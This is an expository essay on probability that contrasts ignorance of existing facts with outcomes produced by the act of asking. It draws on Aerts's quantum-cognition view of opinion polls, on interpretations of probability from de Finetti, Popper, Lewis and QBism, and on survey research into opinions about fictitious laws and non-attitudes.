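# Epistemic and non-epistemic probability: ignorance of existing facts and outcomes produced by the context

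## Two survey questions and two kinds of probability

Many probabilities express ignorance of an existing fact, and philosophers call them epistemic. For example, a nurse who gives a new patient a 40 per cent chance of having blood group A does not know the patient's blood group, which a test will reveal but not change. Non-epistemic probabilities concern outcomes that do not exist yet and that the act of finding out helps to produce. The standard example is the answer of a person who has never thought about a subject and forms an opinion on it only because an interviewer asks. Diederik Aerts, a theoretical physicist in Brussels, and his colleagues took this contrast from quantum mechanics and applied it to opinion polls. They also concluded that probabilities for outcomes made during the questioning do not obey the ordinary mathematical rules, a claim that is much harder to establish.

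Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Human Decision-making*, explain the contrast with two survey questions. Suppose that 100 people answer the question "are you a smoker or not?" and 21 say yes. For a large sample, 0.21 is the probability of finding a smoker in it. Every participant either smoked or did not smoke before the survey began, so this probability reflects a "lack of knowledge about an actuality". Now suppose that they are asked "are you for or against the use of nuclear energy?" and 31 say yes. (Both figures are illustrative.) Aerts and colleagues argue that 0.31 cannot reflect ignorance of an actuality, because some participants very plausibly had no opinion before the survey. Those people formed an answer only when asked, and the context influenced which answer they gave. Context here means everything about the questioning that can affect the outcome,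 including the wording, the setting, and the earlier questions and their order.

The smoking question is a little idealised. Someone who smokes only at weddings may say yes to "do you smoke?" and no to "are you a smoker?", so their answer also depends partly on the interview. A lifelong campaigner against nuclear power, however, holds a view as fixed as a smoker's habit. Whether the interview helps produce an answer therefore depends more on the respondent than on the topic.

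An earlier paper from the group draws it there. Aerts, Gabora and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, divide the people who answer the nuclear question into those already in favour, those already against, and those who form their view "during and hence partly by the test itself". People in the first two groups are settled respondents; the rest are unsettled. Let 20 of the 100 be settled in favour, 45 settled against and 35 unsettled, and let 11 of the unsettled say yes on the day. The total is again 31. A pollster who telephones one of the 100 at random, before anyone has answered, can break the probability of a yes into parts:

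0.20 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × (11/35) = 0.31

The weights 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35 express ignorance of an existing fact, which group the person belongs to. The fraction 11/35 concerns an answer that does not exist yet. So 0.31 mixes both kinds of probability, and it is too strong to say that it cannot express ignorance of an actuality. For 20 of the 31 people who say yes, the survey records an existing fact, as it does for smokers.

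Aerts (1995), in *Quantum Structures*, had already set bounds on the probability of a yes in such mixtures. The lower bound is the share of people certain to say yes, and the upper bound is the share who might say yes. In the example the bounds are 0.20 and 0.55, and the probability is 0.31. The gap between the bounds, 0.35, is the share of unsettled respondents. For the smoking question both bounds are 0.21, and Aerts reserves the name "classical experiment" for cases where the bounds coincide. A result of 31 per cent does not show how many respondents are unsettled, because a population of 31 settled supporters and 69 settled opponents would produce the same figure. That number has to be estimated separately, and polls about fictitious laws give some evidence on it.

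Pollsters usually deal with people who have no opinion by adding a "don't know" box. *Towards a quantum evolutionary scheme*, by Aerts, Czachor and D'Hooghe, uses the legalisation of soft drugs as its example and argues that the box does not solve the problem. A person who forms a view during the interview did not have "no opinion" as an answer beforehand, and ticking the box is itself a response to being asked. This seems right. The paper also claims that classical statistics does not apply to such a survey, but that does not follow from the existence of the unsettled group alone. A statistician can describe a population in which 35 people answer partly by chance, and the sum above is such a description.

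### The classical rules

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out these rules of probability in 1933. They start from a sample space, the set of all possibilities under consideration. If a pollster draws one person at random from the survey, the sample space is the set of 100 respondents. An event is a subset of the sample space, such as the 21 smokers. A probability measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, and assigns 1 to the whole space. When events do not overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. The smokers have probability 0.21 and the non-smokers 0.79, so together they have probability 1.

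Suppose that the answers to the two questions combine as follows.

| | For nuclear energy | Against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Non-smokers | 22 | 57 | 79 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Among smokers, the probability of favouring nuclear energy is 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43. Among non-smokers it is 0.22/0.79, about 0.28. The law of total probability recovers the overall figure as a weighted average:

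P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Here that is 0.21 × 0.43 + 0.79 × 0.28, which gives 0.31.

Within a single table the law is true by arithmetic, but it becomes a testable claim when the numbers come from different surveys. Suppose one sample hears only the nuclear question, and 31 per cent say yes. A second sample, drawn in the same way and large enough to rule out luck, hears the smoking question first, and the weighted average of its yes answers on nuclear energy is 38 per cent. No single table can hold both results if "yes to nuclear energy" is the same event in both surveys. A defender of the classical rules can reply that the events differ, because one yes followed a question about smoking and the other did not. Much of the dispute over Aerts's conclusion is about whether that reply is fair.

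Several questions share one classical model when a single sample space and a single probability measure reproduce all the observed frequencies, with "yes" to each question as a fixed subset. For three yes-no questions, this means a list of eight types of respondent, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no, with weights that add up to 1. Sometimes no weights fit the observed frequencies. Since there are only two answers, every type gives the same answer to at least two of the three questions, so the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of questions must add up to at least 1. If three separate samples each answered a different pair, and only 20 per cent of each sample gave matching answers, the sum would be 0.6 and no weights would fit.

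A single question can never produce a failure of this sort. Aerts, Broekaert and Gabora (2003) illustrate this with a die in *A Case for Applying an Abstracted Quantum Formalism to Cognition*. The die can be described as being in an uncertain state, because nobody knows exactly how it will be thrown, and meeting a known table. It can also be described as being in a known state, lying in a cup, while nobody knows what the hand holding the cup will do. The second description moves the uncertainty from the die to its context, but the mathematical model is the same in both, and it is classical. Any difference in kind between the probabilities 0.21 and 0.31 therefore cannot be detected from either number alone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, where Aerts and colleagues go directly from the nuclear question to the statement that probabilities of this type are non-Kolmogorovian, that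 is, outside the classical rules. On the group's earlier account, only a set of related measurements could show that.

### Three separate claims

Someone who says that an unsettled respondent's answer is "created by the question" may mean that no answer existed beforehand, that nothing determined beforehand which answer the respondent would give, or that no single classical model can account for all the resulting frequencies. These claims are logically distinct, but writers on the subject often treat them as the same.

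*Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) reports figures from a real poll based on a scene in the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which a civil servant explains how to obtain opposite poll results by asking leading questions. After questions about youth crime and school discipline, 45 per cent of respondents favoured reintroducing national service and 38 per cent opposed it. After questions about war and armaments, 48 per cent opposed it. The percentages by themselves are consistent with classical probability, although the paper concludes that outcomes which depend on context in this way are "not compatible with laws of classical probability". If each element of the sample space is a pair consisting of a respondent and a version of the questionnaire, both results are ordinary conditional probabilities, with the probability of opposition being 0.38 given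 one version and 0.48 given the other. The figures do rule out the simpler model in which each person has a fixed answer that both questionnaires merely record.

A respondent can have no answer before the interview and still be certain to give a particular one. For example, a voter who has never heard of a bill has no opinion on it until the interview, but if she always adopts her party's position when she learns it, she is certain to give the party's answer.

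Aerts's own theory of measurement generalises this example. Its central idea, the hidden measurement, is that chance comes from ignorance of which exact interaction takes place, not of the state of the thing measured. *The hidden measurement formalism* describes an ordinary measurement as a mixture of more finely specified, deterministic ones. In *The Born rule from a consistency requirement on hidden measurements*, the outcome is a function of the state of the entity and the state of the apparatus, each of which has an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose an unsettled survey respondent would say yes to a friendly interviewer and no to a brusque one, and 30 per cent of interviewers are friendly. The answer does not exist until the two people meet, but their states then determine it completely. The probability of a yes is 0.3, in a classical sample space with two elements.

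Real chance would not break the rules either, at least not for one question. If a decaying atom in the respondent's brain determined the answer, with a 0.3 chance of a yes, the probabilities of yes and no would still add up to 1. The physicist Nicolas Gisin (1991) seems to disagree. He holds that Kolmogorov's axioms serve well for epistemic probabilities but "are not adapted" to truly non-deterministic events. It is hard to see what the axioms get wrong for a single event of that kind, so the case for replacing them has to come from situations in which several different measurements are possible.

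Questions can also interfere with one another when every answer already exists. Svozil (2026), in *Complementarity in Social Measurement*, constructs several such cases. In one, a firm assesses job applicants who are all-rounders, analysts with weaker social skills, communicators with weaker analytical skills, or still developing both. A written test identifies the all-rounders and the analysts but classes both the communicators and the developing applicants as "at-risk". An interview identifies the all-rounders and the communicators but classes both the analysts and the developing applicants as "at-risk". Whichever assessment comes first distorts the other, through test anxiety or social priming, so the firm must choose one for each applicant. If the four types make up 10, 30, 20 and 40 per cent of the pool respectively, the test classes 60 per cent as at-risk and the interview 70 per cent.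 The firm cannot learn both results for the same person undisturbed, yet each applicant has a definite type throughout, and each percentage is simply the sum of the shares of the types in that category. Evidence that one question disturbs the answer to another is therefore not by itself evidence that the second answer did not already exist.

A question that changes the person is still connected to a failure of the classical rules. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) states that the invasiveness of a measurement, meaning that it disturbs what it measures, is equivalent to the possibility of violating the law of total probability. An invasive question makes a violation possible but does not guarantee one, and only data from more than one arrangement of questions can show whether a violation occurs.

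### From quantum measurement to opinion polls

The contrast between finding a property and producing one comes from physics. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, a particle generally has no definite value of a quantity such as spin until it is measured, and the theory gives only the probabilities of the possible results. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann offered a proof that no hidden properties of the particle that fixed each result in advance could reproduce those probabilities. As Aerts and colleagues recount, the physicist John Bell later found that one of von Neumann's assumptions need not hold, and built a counterexample for a specific system.

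Aerts (1986), in *A possible explanation for the probabilities of quantum mechanics*, looked for the hidden element in the measurement instead of the particle. Over the following years, he illustrated the proposal with a mechanical model in which an elastic band breaks at an unknown point. The proposal requires only that a measurement changes the thing measured and that we don't know exactly how. It is therefore not limited to small particles, and interviews seem to meet both conditions.

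*From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I* (Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo, 2024) describes how the group moved from physics to psychology. In one example from that period, a child says she is not hungry, accepts an offer of chocolate, and then says she is hungry when asked again. The offer has changed the child's state, much as a measurement changes a particle's. The exchange breaks no law of probability, since a child can have no appetite at one moment and be hungry the next. The first published application was *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes* (Aerts and Aerts, 1995). Its abstract presents a new approach to the role of the observer in statistics and describes classical probability theory as inadequate for this purpose. Aerts and Aerts published the paper in the first issue of a new journal, *Foundations of Science*,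 where they expected reviewers to be more open than usual. By the group's account, another ten years passed before quantum cognition, the use of quantum mathematics to model human judgement, began to develop as a field. Later works often date the 1995 paper to 1994, including *Unifying Decision-Making* (2018), which credits it with founding the field.

The vocabulary changes between papers, which can easily mislead a reader. The abstract of the 1995 paper on quantum structures concludes that quantum probabilities are "epistemic and not ontological". Aerts meant that they too reflect ignorance, but of the measurement process rather than the state of the thing measured. He added that quantum mechanics is therefore compatible with determinism of the whole. *From Quantum Axiomatics to Quantum Conceptuality* (2018) keeps the same division. Classical probabilities express incomplete knowledge of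 the state, while quantum probabilities belong to the extreme case in which the state is fully known and the interaction is as unknown as it can be. The smokers example in the 2018 overview leaves out ignorance of the interaction, so a reader who knew only that passage might suppose that quantum probabilities were no longer thought to involve ignorance at all.

Other papers use these words differently. *God may not play dice, but human observers surely do* (2012) accepts that probabilities arising from hidden measurements are epistemic, but counts the systems as genuinely indeterministic because nobody can remove the ignorance behind those probabilities. *An epistemic interpretation of quantum probability via contextuality* (2018) also applies "epistemic" to probabilities that need not satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. *Quantum Cognitive Triad* (2020) distinguishes subjective from objective uncertainty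 using the example of a book. The number of pages is objectively uncertain while the author is still writing, but once the book is finished the number exists, and a person who has not looked is only ignorant of it.

This disagreement is partly about words. All sides can accept that the smoker's habit existed before the survey and that the unsettled respondent's opinion did not. They disagree about whether complete knowledge of the interview, including the interviewer's tone of voice, would make that opinion predictable, and about whether anyone could have such knowledge even in principle. It is more convenient to use "epistemic" only for ignorance of a property that the person or thing already has. The probability that the unsettled respondent says yes is then non-epistemic, even if Aerts was right in 1995 that it results from ignorance of the measurement.

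## A coin under the hand and a coin in the air

In *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), an essay that Scientific American reprinted from Nature, the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines asking somebody for the probability that a coin will come up heads. The person says 50–50. Spiegelhalter then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it with his hand and asks, "What's your probability it's heads now?" Most people hesitate before grudgingly giving the same answer. Before the flip, their uncertainty was aleatory because it concerned a future they could not know. Now it is epistemic, because the coin has landed and they could find out the result by lifting his hand.

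Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin, to show that even the first 50–50 rested on trust in him. He concludes that outside quantum physics, and a few cases such as roulette wheels and the inheritance of genes, people construct numerical probabilities from judgements and often doubtful assumptions. In *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman replied that the same could apply to almost any area of mathematics. He has a point, because a surveyor who calculates the area of a field trusts the tape measure and assumes that the ground is flat, yet the field still has an area. Showing that probabilities exist only in people's minds therefore takes a further argument.

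### Belief, propensity and chance

The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", in capitals, in the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, which the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers annotates in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*. He meant that a probability measures somebody's uncertainty and is not a feature of the world. It "makes no difference", he wrote, whether the uncertainty concerns an unforeseeable future or an unnoticed past. Suppose that someone has to guess the digits in a table. They may be random, or they may be the 2,001st to the 3,000th decimals of pi, which are certain and which anyone could in principle compute. As long as the guesser cannot tell which they are, the probabilities should be the same. On this view, called subjectivism, uncertainty about a coin in the air differs from uncertainty about a coin under the hand only in that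 the first concerns the future and the second the past.

Harold Jeffreys, whom Wagenmakers also quotes, treated probability as a matter of reasoning from evidence, but he denied that the 10,000th figure of the number e has a probability of 0.1 of being a 5. He argued that the rules of mathematics either entail that it is a 5 or contradict it, so the probability is 1 or 0. Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti and wonders why a forecaster must take all of mathematics into account when nobody has to take all of physics into account before calling a coin toss.

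A more serious objection is that subjectivism permits too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes an orthodox version with only two requirements: a person's probabilities must obey the mathematical rules, and the person must update them correctly on new evidence. Someone could meet both and still be 99.9 per cent sure, for no reason, that the coin under the hand shows heads. Many subjectivists therefore add further requirements, for example that beliefs should match known frequencies. De Finetti himself did not, but he did not think that anything goes either. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, stresses that he regarded probability as the logic of coherent belief, where Spiegelhalter recommends acting as if probability existed. (Beliefs are coherent when no set of bets based on them guarantees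 a loss.)

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that subjectivists could not make sense of repeating an experiment. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) pointed out that for a subjectivist, the relevant conditions include everything the observer knows. The eighteenth toss of a coin therefore happens under different conditions from the seventeenth, because the observer has seen the seventeenth. Popper added that if more tosses improve an estimate, there must be a true value for it to approach.

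De Finetti had an answer to this in a theorem he proved in 1931. Suppose that a person's probability for a series of results does not depend on their order, so that heads-heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads-heads. The person must then act as if every toss had the same unknown chance of heads and their beliefs were spread over its possible values. Somebody who does not believe in chances can therefore learn from repeated tosses exactly as someone who does would. Popper could still ask why it is reasonable to ignore the order, unless the physical conditions stay the same from toss to toss.

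In *Probability, Propensity and Probability of Propensities (and of Probabilities)*, the physicist Giulio D'Agostini brings the two ideas together in an experiment with six boxes of five balls. The first box has no white balls, the next has one, and so on up to five. He picks a box at random without revealing which. The probability of drawing a white ball from it is 1/2, the same as for another box that everyone can see contains five white balls and five black. If he then draws a white ball from each of these two boxes and puts it back, the probability of white stays at 1/2 for the known box but rises to 11/15, or about 0.73, for the mystery box, because a white ball is more likely to come from a box with many white balls. The contents of the mystery box haven't changed, so D'Agostini says that the probability is "certainly not in the box". The box does contain a certain proportion of white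 balls, which gives it a tendency to yield white. He calls that tendency a propensity and treats the probability as a belief about it.

Popper wanted the propensity itself to be the probability. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had proposed something similar in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a man's habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce placed this property in the die, while Popper placed it in the whole arrangement for throwing it. Popper's choice suits coins better, because a coin has no tendency of its own to land heads half the time. If someone drops it heads up from a millimetre above the table, it will land heads every time.

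Popper needed propensities to make sense of statements about single events in quantum mechanics, such as that a radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. In his earlier work he explained them through frequencies, so that an arrangement has a propensity of 1/2 to produce heads if it would produce heads about half the time over a long series of repetitions. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that there is no strict connection between the two, because a fair coin could land heads a thousand times running, although this is extremely improbable.

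Appleby notes in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing* that every particular sequence of 100 fair tosses has the same tiny probability, 1 in 2 to the power of 100. A jumbled sequence with 50 heads is exactly as improbable as 100 heads in a row, so if we treated anything that improbable as impossible for practical purposes, we would have to conclude that the coin was unfair whatever sequence came up. A run of 100 heads is suspicious only to someone who already takes seriously an alternative, such as a two-headed coin. Popper later dropped the link with frequencies and spoke of propensities in single cases. Critics complained that nobody could test such claims, and compared them to the "dormitive virtue" with which Molière's doctor explains why opium makes people sleep.

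Propensities also do little to explain the probability for the coin under the hand, because the toss is over and no arrangement remains that could produce either face. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a related point in 1985 with a medical test: a sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive result has no propensity to have come from a sick patient. Similarly, if someone chooses at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin, tosses it and gets heads, the probability that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. This probability is valid, but the coin was already chosen before the toss, so 2/3 can only describe what an observer should believe.

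David Lewis accepted both beliefs and objective chances, and his main concern was how they fit together. The "chance setup", according to Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, consists of the coin, the tosser, the landing surface, the air and the surroundings. He linked belief to chance with what he called the Principal Principle. Let A be the proposition that the coin lands heads, X the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E any other evidence that bears on A only by bearing on its chance. Lewis calls such evidence admissible. A reasonable person's initial degree of belief C then satisfies

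C(A given X and E) = x

Someone certain that the chance is 50 per cent should therefore believe in heads to degree 50 per cent, even after learning that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis grants that it may be unreasonable to remain certain in the face of such evidence, but the belief about the next toss has to follow the belief about the chance. Someone unsure of the chance should take an average. In Lewis's example, a person gives 27 per cent credence to a chance of 50 per cent, 22 per cent to a chance of 35 per cent, and 51 per cent to a chance of 80 per cent:

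0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

Lewis also held that chances change with time, and that "What's past is no longer chancy." Once the coin has landed, the chance of heads is 1 or 0. This would account for Spiegelhalter's demonstration. Before the toss, the audience is sure the chance is 1/2. Afterwards they know the chance is 1 or 0 but not which, so they average the two, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 is again 0.5. Lewis's view might also explain why they hesitate.

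Lewis derived the rule about the past by assuming that historical information is always admissible. The philosopher Carl Hoefer rejects this assumption. He thinks the toss had a chance of 1/2 and still has it, and that people simply tend to know more about the past than about the future. In *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, Eagle (2012) concludes that arguments about admissibility cannot settle the matter, because each side will classify the evidence to suit its view of chance. He defends Lewis's conclusion on other grounds, but only for worlds broadly like ours.

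A greater difficulty for Lewis is that physics may determine how the coin lands. He thought that tosses were chancy because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break at random. He also thought that chance and determinism are incompatible, so if he was wrong about tosses and they are determined, the chance of heads is already 1 or 0 while the coin is in the air. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* lists several philosophers who disagree and allow a chance of 1/2 in a deterministic world.

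### Ignorance or chance, existing or produced

If physics determines the toss, the audience is merely ignorant in both halves of Spiegelhalter's demonstration. But a spinning coin does not yet have a result for them to be ignorant of, and if Spiegelhalter catches it, the timing of his catch helps decide which face it shows. Whether an outcome involves real chance is therefore a separate question from whether it existed before somebody acted to find it out.

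| | The outcome exists before anyone asks | Asking helps to produce the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No real chance | A decimal of pi in a table that nobody has opened | Whether a match from a partly damp box lights when someone strikes it |
| Real chance at some stage | An unread printout of the time at which an atom decayed | A particle's spin, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics |

The match is the easiest case to overlook. There is no flame in the box, and striking a match produces one, but whether the match lights depends entirely on how dry it is and how hard someone strikes it. If 70 of the 100 matches are dry enough, a person who picks one at random can expect a flame with probability 0.7. Unsettled respondents whose answers follow strictly from the interviewer's manner belong in the same cell. So do Aerts's hidden measurements, if the unknown interaction fixes the result.

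The printout is harder to classify. Chance played a part when the atom decayed, but Lewis would say that only ignorance remains once the printer has recorded the time. Hoefer would say that the chance hasn't changed, though both can accept that the time is already on the paper.

For Aerts, a probability is non-epistemic only if the act of finding out contributes to the result, so an outcome does not qualify merely because it lies in the future. Tomorrow's rain does not exist yet, but forecasting it does not help cause it. The aleatory uncertainty in Spiegelhalter's essay is broader and covers both the rain and the coin.

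### An answer that would have been given

The match also suggests an objection to Aerts. There was no flame in the box, but the match was already dry. Similarly, a woman who has never thought about nuclear energy has no opinion on it, but there may already be a fact about what she would say if this interviewer asked her this question now. If so, the probability of a yes would express the pollster's ignorance of an existing fact, as it does when the question is whether she smokes. This dispositional objection has a natural precursor in Peirce's "would-be."

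Popper's disagreement with Peirce suggests a reply. The supposed fact concerns the woman together with the interviewer, the wording and the moment, so it is not a fact about her opinion. This argument is incomplete, because sugar dissolves only in a liquid and people still rightly count solubility as a property of the sugar. But sugar dissolves in any ordinary cup of tea, whoever stirs it, whereas an unsettled respondent may answer differently in two interviews that the pollster regards as the same.

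In the nuclear survey of 100 people, 20 were settled in favour, 45 were settled against and 35 were unsettled. Suppose that 11 of the unsettled would say yes to a brusque interviewer and no to a friendly one, while the other 24 would do the reverse. Brusque interviewers will then record 31 yes answers and friendly ones 44. If a pollster knows that the interviewer will be brusque, 0.31 is the probability of picking someone already disposed to say yes to that interviewer. The objector is right that this probability reflects ignorance of an existing fact. But the pollster wanted to know how many people support nuclear energy, and both counts are too high because only 20 people supported it before the interviews began.

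The objection also assumes that there is always a fact about what a person would say. Lewis rejected a similar assumption about coins. He argued that if someone tossed a coin forever, there is no particular sequence of results that would come up, only countless sequences that might. If real chance affects the woman's answer, then before the interview it is true only that she might say yes and might say no. Even a pollster who knew everything about her and the interviewer could give only a probability for each answer.

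An ordinary poll can't show whether that is so. If each of the 35 unsettled people has an 11/35 chance of saying yes to a brusque interviewer and a 24/35 chance of saying yes to a friendly one, the expected totals are again 31 and 44. Sending the two types of interviewer to random halves of a large sample would show that some people are unsettled, but not whether their answers were fixed beforehand. An objector can also assign each person a separate disposition for every wording, order and setting, and so match any percentages the polls produce. This makes the objection impossible to refute with poll results, but also useless for predicting how people will answer in a setting nobody has tried.

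The objection therefore weakens the claim that ignorance plays no part in these probabilities more than it weakens the distinction itself, because the interview can help produce an answer even when that answer is fully predictable.

### Created outcomes and personal beliefs

QBism (pronounced "cubism", from "quantum Bayesianism") takes the separation further. It is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that the physicists Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed from work they began in the early 2000s. QBists hold that a measurement is an action a person takes on the world, and that the outcome is the experience the world's response produces in that person. In their view, the measurement does not reveal an existing value. Yet they agree with de Finetti that every probability, including those in quantum mechanics, is somebody's degree of belief.

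Conversations with Fuchs led Appleby to a similar view of probability, which he explains with a lottery. Alice buys one of a million tickets and wins, although she could not reasonably have expected to. Her win does not refute the claim that she could not have expected it, because that claim is about what it was reasonable to believe. This account does not require the winning number to exist when Alice buys her ticket.

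QBists apply the idea even to certainty. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen proposed that if someone can predict a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, something in reality must already correspond to it. QBists reject this, because for them a probability of 1 is only a very firm belief. In a more everyday example, a voter always adopts her party's position, so a friend can be certain of her answer before she has one.

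Some critics have accused QBists of solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind exists, because QBism holds that each outcome is personal to whoever experiences it. QBists reply that the world responds to our actions in ways no one controls. Other critics say the theory explains too little, which seems to me the harder objection to answer.

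## Opinions about a law that does not exist

Aerts's contrast depends on some people forming their answers to a survey while they take it. This is hard to confirm with a question about nuclear energy, because researchers cannot see which respondents already had an opinion. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati avoided this problem by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. The researchers had invented the act, so nobody could already have had an opinion on it.

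Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes*, a review of research on the subject, that a third of the sample took a side. Bishop's team also gave some respondents an explicit chance to say they had no opinion before asking the question, and only about one in ten of them took a side (Sturgis and Smith, 2010, *Fictitious issues revisited*). Survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions.

Everyone in the survey lacked an opinion about the Act, and a third of them gave one anyway. This does not show that a third of people lack opinions on real issues. Suppose 30 out of 100 people have never thought about a real proposal, and a third of them answer regardless. If the other 70 all have opinions and give them, the poll records 80 opinions, 10 of which did not exist before the interview.

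The rate also varies widely between surveys. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national American sample about two real bills so obscure that only a handful of people would have known them, and 26 to 31 per cent gave an opinion. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that when the polling company YouGov repeated Bishop's question in Britain, 9 per cent wanted to repeal the Act and 9 per cent wanted to keep it. Sturgis and Smith asked British respondents in 2006 about two invented bills, and 15 and 11 per cent took sides. Another fifth to a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", perhaps to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill.

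*Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher rates from a 2019 online survey in Germany. The researchers asked 1,288 adults whether their opinion of each of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight of the organisations were real, including Greenpeace and the United Nations, and six were invented. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" button. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them this. The table gives the percentage of respondents who expressed an opinion of each invented organisation.

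| Invented organisation | No "don't know" button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86 | 63 |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78 | 41 |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66 | 24 |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65 | 22 |
| World Space Agency | 59 | 21 |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 40 | 8 |

The button made a large difference, but not everyone who uses such an option lacks an opinion. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *'No Opinion'-Filters*, found that a strongly worded invitation to say "no opinion" leads people to expect difficult questions, which discourages them from giving general opinions they may well hold. Others say "don't know" because they are torn. In an American survey on wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers judged that 45 per cent of the "don't know" answers came from ambivalent people and the rest from people with no opinion.

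### Guessing what the question means

The names in the German survey help explain the differences. An Environmental Court sounds as if it protects the environment, but respondents can't tell from its name what the Herbert Schmaar Foundation does. Most people who answer such questions seem to guess at the subject and then apply a view they already have. Smith describes how this worked for one of Schuman and Presser's bills, the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. A respondent who supports efforts to curb inflation assumes from the name that the Act is one of them, and therefore supports it.

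YouGov's British poll shows how strongly a hint can affect answers. YouGov asked one group only about repeal, but told a second group that some Conservative politicians wanted it and a third that some Labour politicians did. *The degree of tribal partisanship in the UK is high* points out that, since the law did not exist, any effect of naming a party had nothing to do with the law. With no party named, 12 per cent of Labour voters were for repeal and 11 per cent against. When told that Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10 per cent were for it and 24 per cent against. When told that Labour politicians did, 19 per cent were for it and 4 per cent against. Jones warns that these subgroups were small, but Conservative voters showed a similar pattern.

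An earlier question can also affect whether people give an opinion. Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer asked about interest before the bills, although the difference was clear for only one of the two bills. They had expected this, reasoning that someone who has just claimed to follow politics will want to be consistent.

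Researchers disagree about how much thought goes into the guess. Schuman and Presser recorded remarks in which respondents tried to work out what the bills were about. In the German survey, people took about three seconds per invented organisation on average, and quicker answers were more likely to be opinions. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people pick up the clue in the name but do not deliberate over it. Few respondents answered slowly, so the survey provides little evidence about people who stop to think.

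These findings support Aerts in that the opinion about the Monetary Control Act did not exist before the interview, and the wording helped to produce it. But the respondent already had a view on inflation, and anyone who knew that view and could foresee the respondent's guess about the act could have predicted the answer. The fictitious laws are therefore good evidence that people form opinions during interviews, but much weaker evidence that chance decides which opinions they form.

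### Asking the same people again

The political scientist Philip Converse had reached a more drastic conclusion from questions about real issues. He used a national survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to Smith, the correlations between people's answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Yet the overall percentages giving each answer barely changed. The correlations over four years were also typically as high as those over two, whereas one would expect them to be lower if people were gradually changing their minds.

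Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a real opinion that never changes and the rest choose at random each time. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. People who gave the same answer twice are a mixture of those with real opinions and those who repeated themselves by chance. The model fitted one question, about power and housing, almost perfectly, and came close on the others. On its most extreme reading, up to 80 per cent of people had no real position on an issue. Converse called their answers non-attitudes.

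A small example shows why this evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people answer the same yes-no question three times. Of these, 18 always say yes, 18 always say no, and 64 toss a mental coin each time. On average, 8 of the coin-tossers will give each of the eight possible sequences of answers. With the fixed opinions included, 26 people say yes three times, 26 say no three times, and 8 give each of the six mixed sequences. The correlation between answers in any two interviews is 0.36, within the range that Converse found.

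Now suppose instead that 50 people support the proposal and 50 oppose it, and that nobody ever changes their mind. The question is so vague, however, that each person gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time. The expected numbers for yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no are then

50 × 0.8³ + 50 × 0.2³ = 26

50 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 50 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 8

The other sequences also match those of the first population. Three interviews therefore cannot distinguish the first population, where 64 people have no opinion, from the second, where everyone has one. Converse's test on the people who switched sides also gives the same result for both. In principle, a fourth interview would distinguish them, because 44 people in the first population would give the same answer every time, compared with about 41 in the second. In practice, detecting a difference that small would require a large sample and no real changes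 of mind.

The second population is a simple version of a reply that Christopher Achen made in 1975 after reanalysing the same interviews. Achen concluded that the error was "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents", as quoted by Smith. In 1979 Robert Erikson also reanalysed the interviews and rejected a literal reading of the black-and-white model. Converse objected that the same team had written reliable questions on other topics and was unlikely to have written unreliable ones on public policy. He added that candidates for Congress gave much more coherent answers on the same issues. Smith considers the second argument weak, because nobody had interviewed the candidates repeatedly and the questions they were asked were often notably different.

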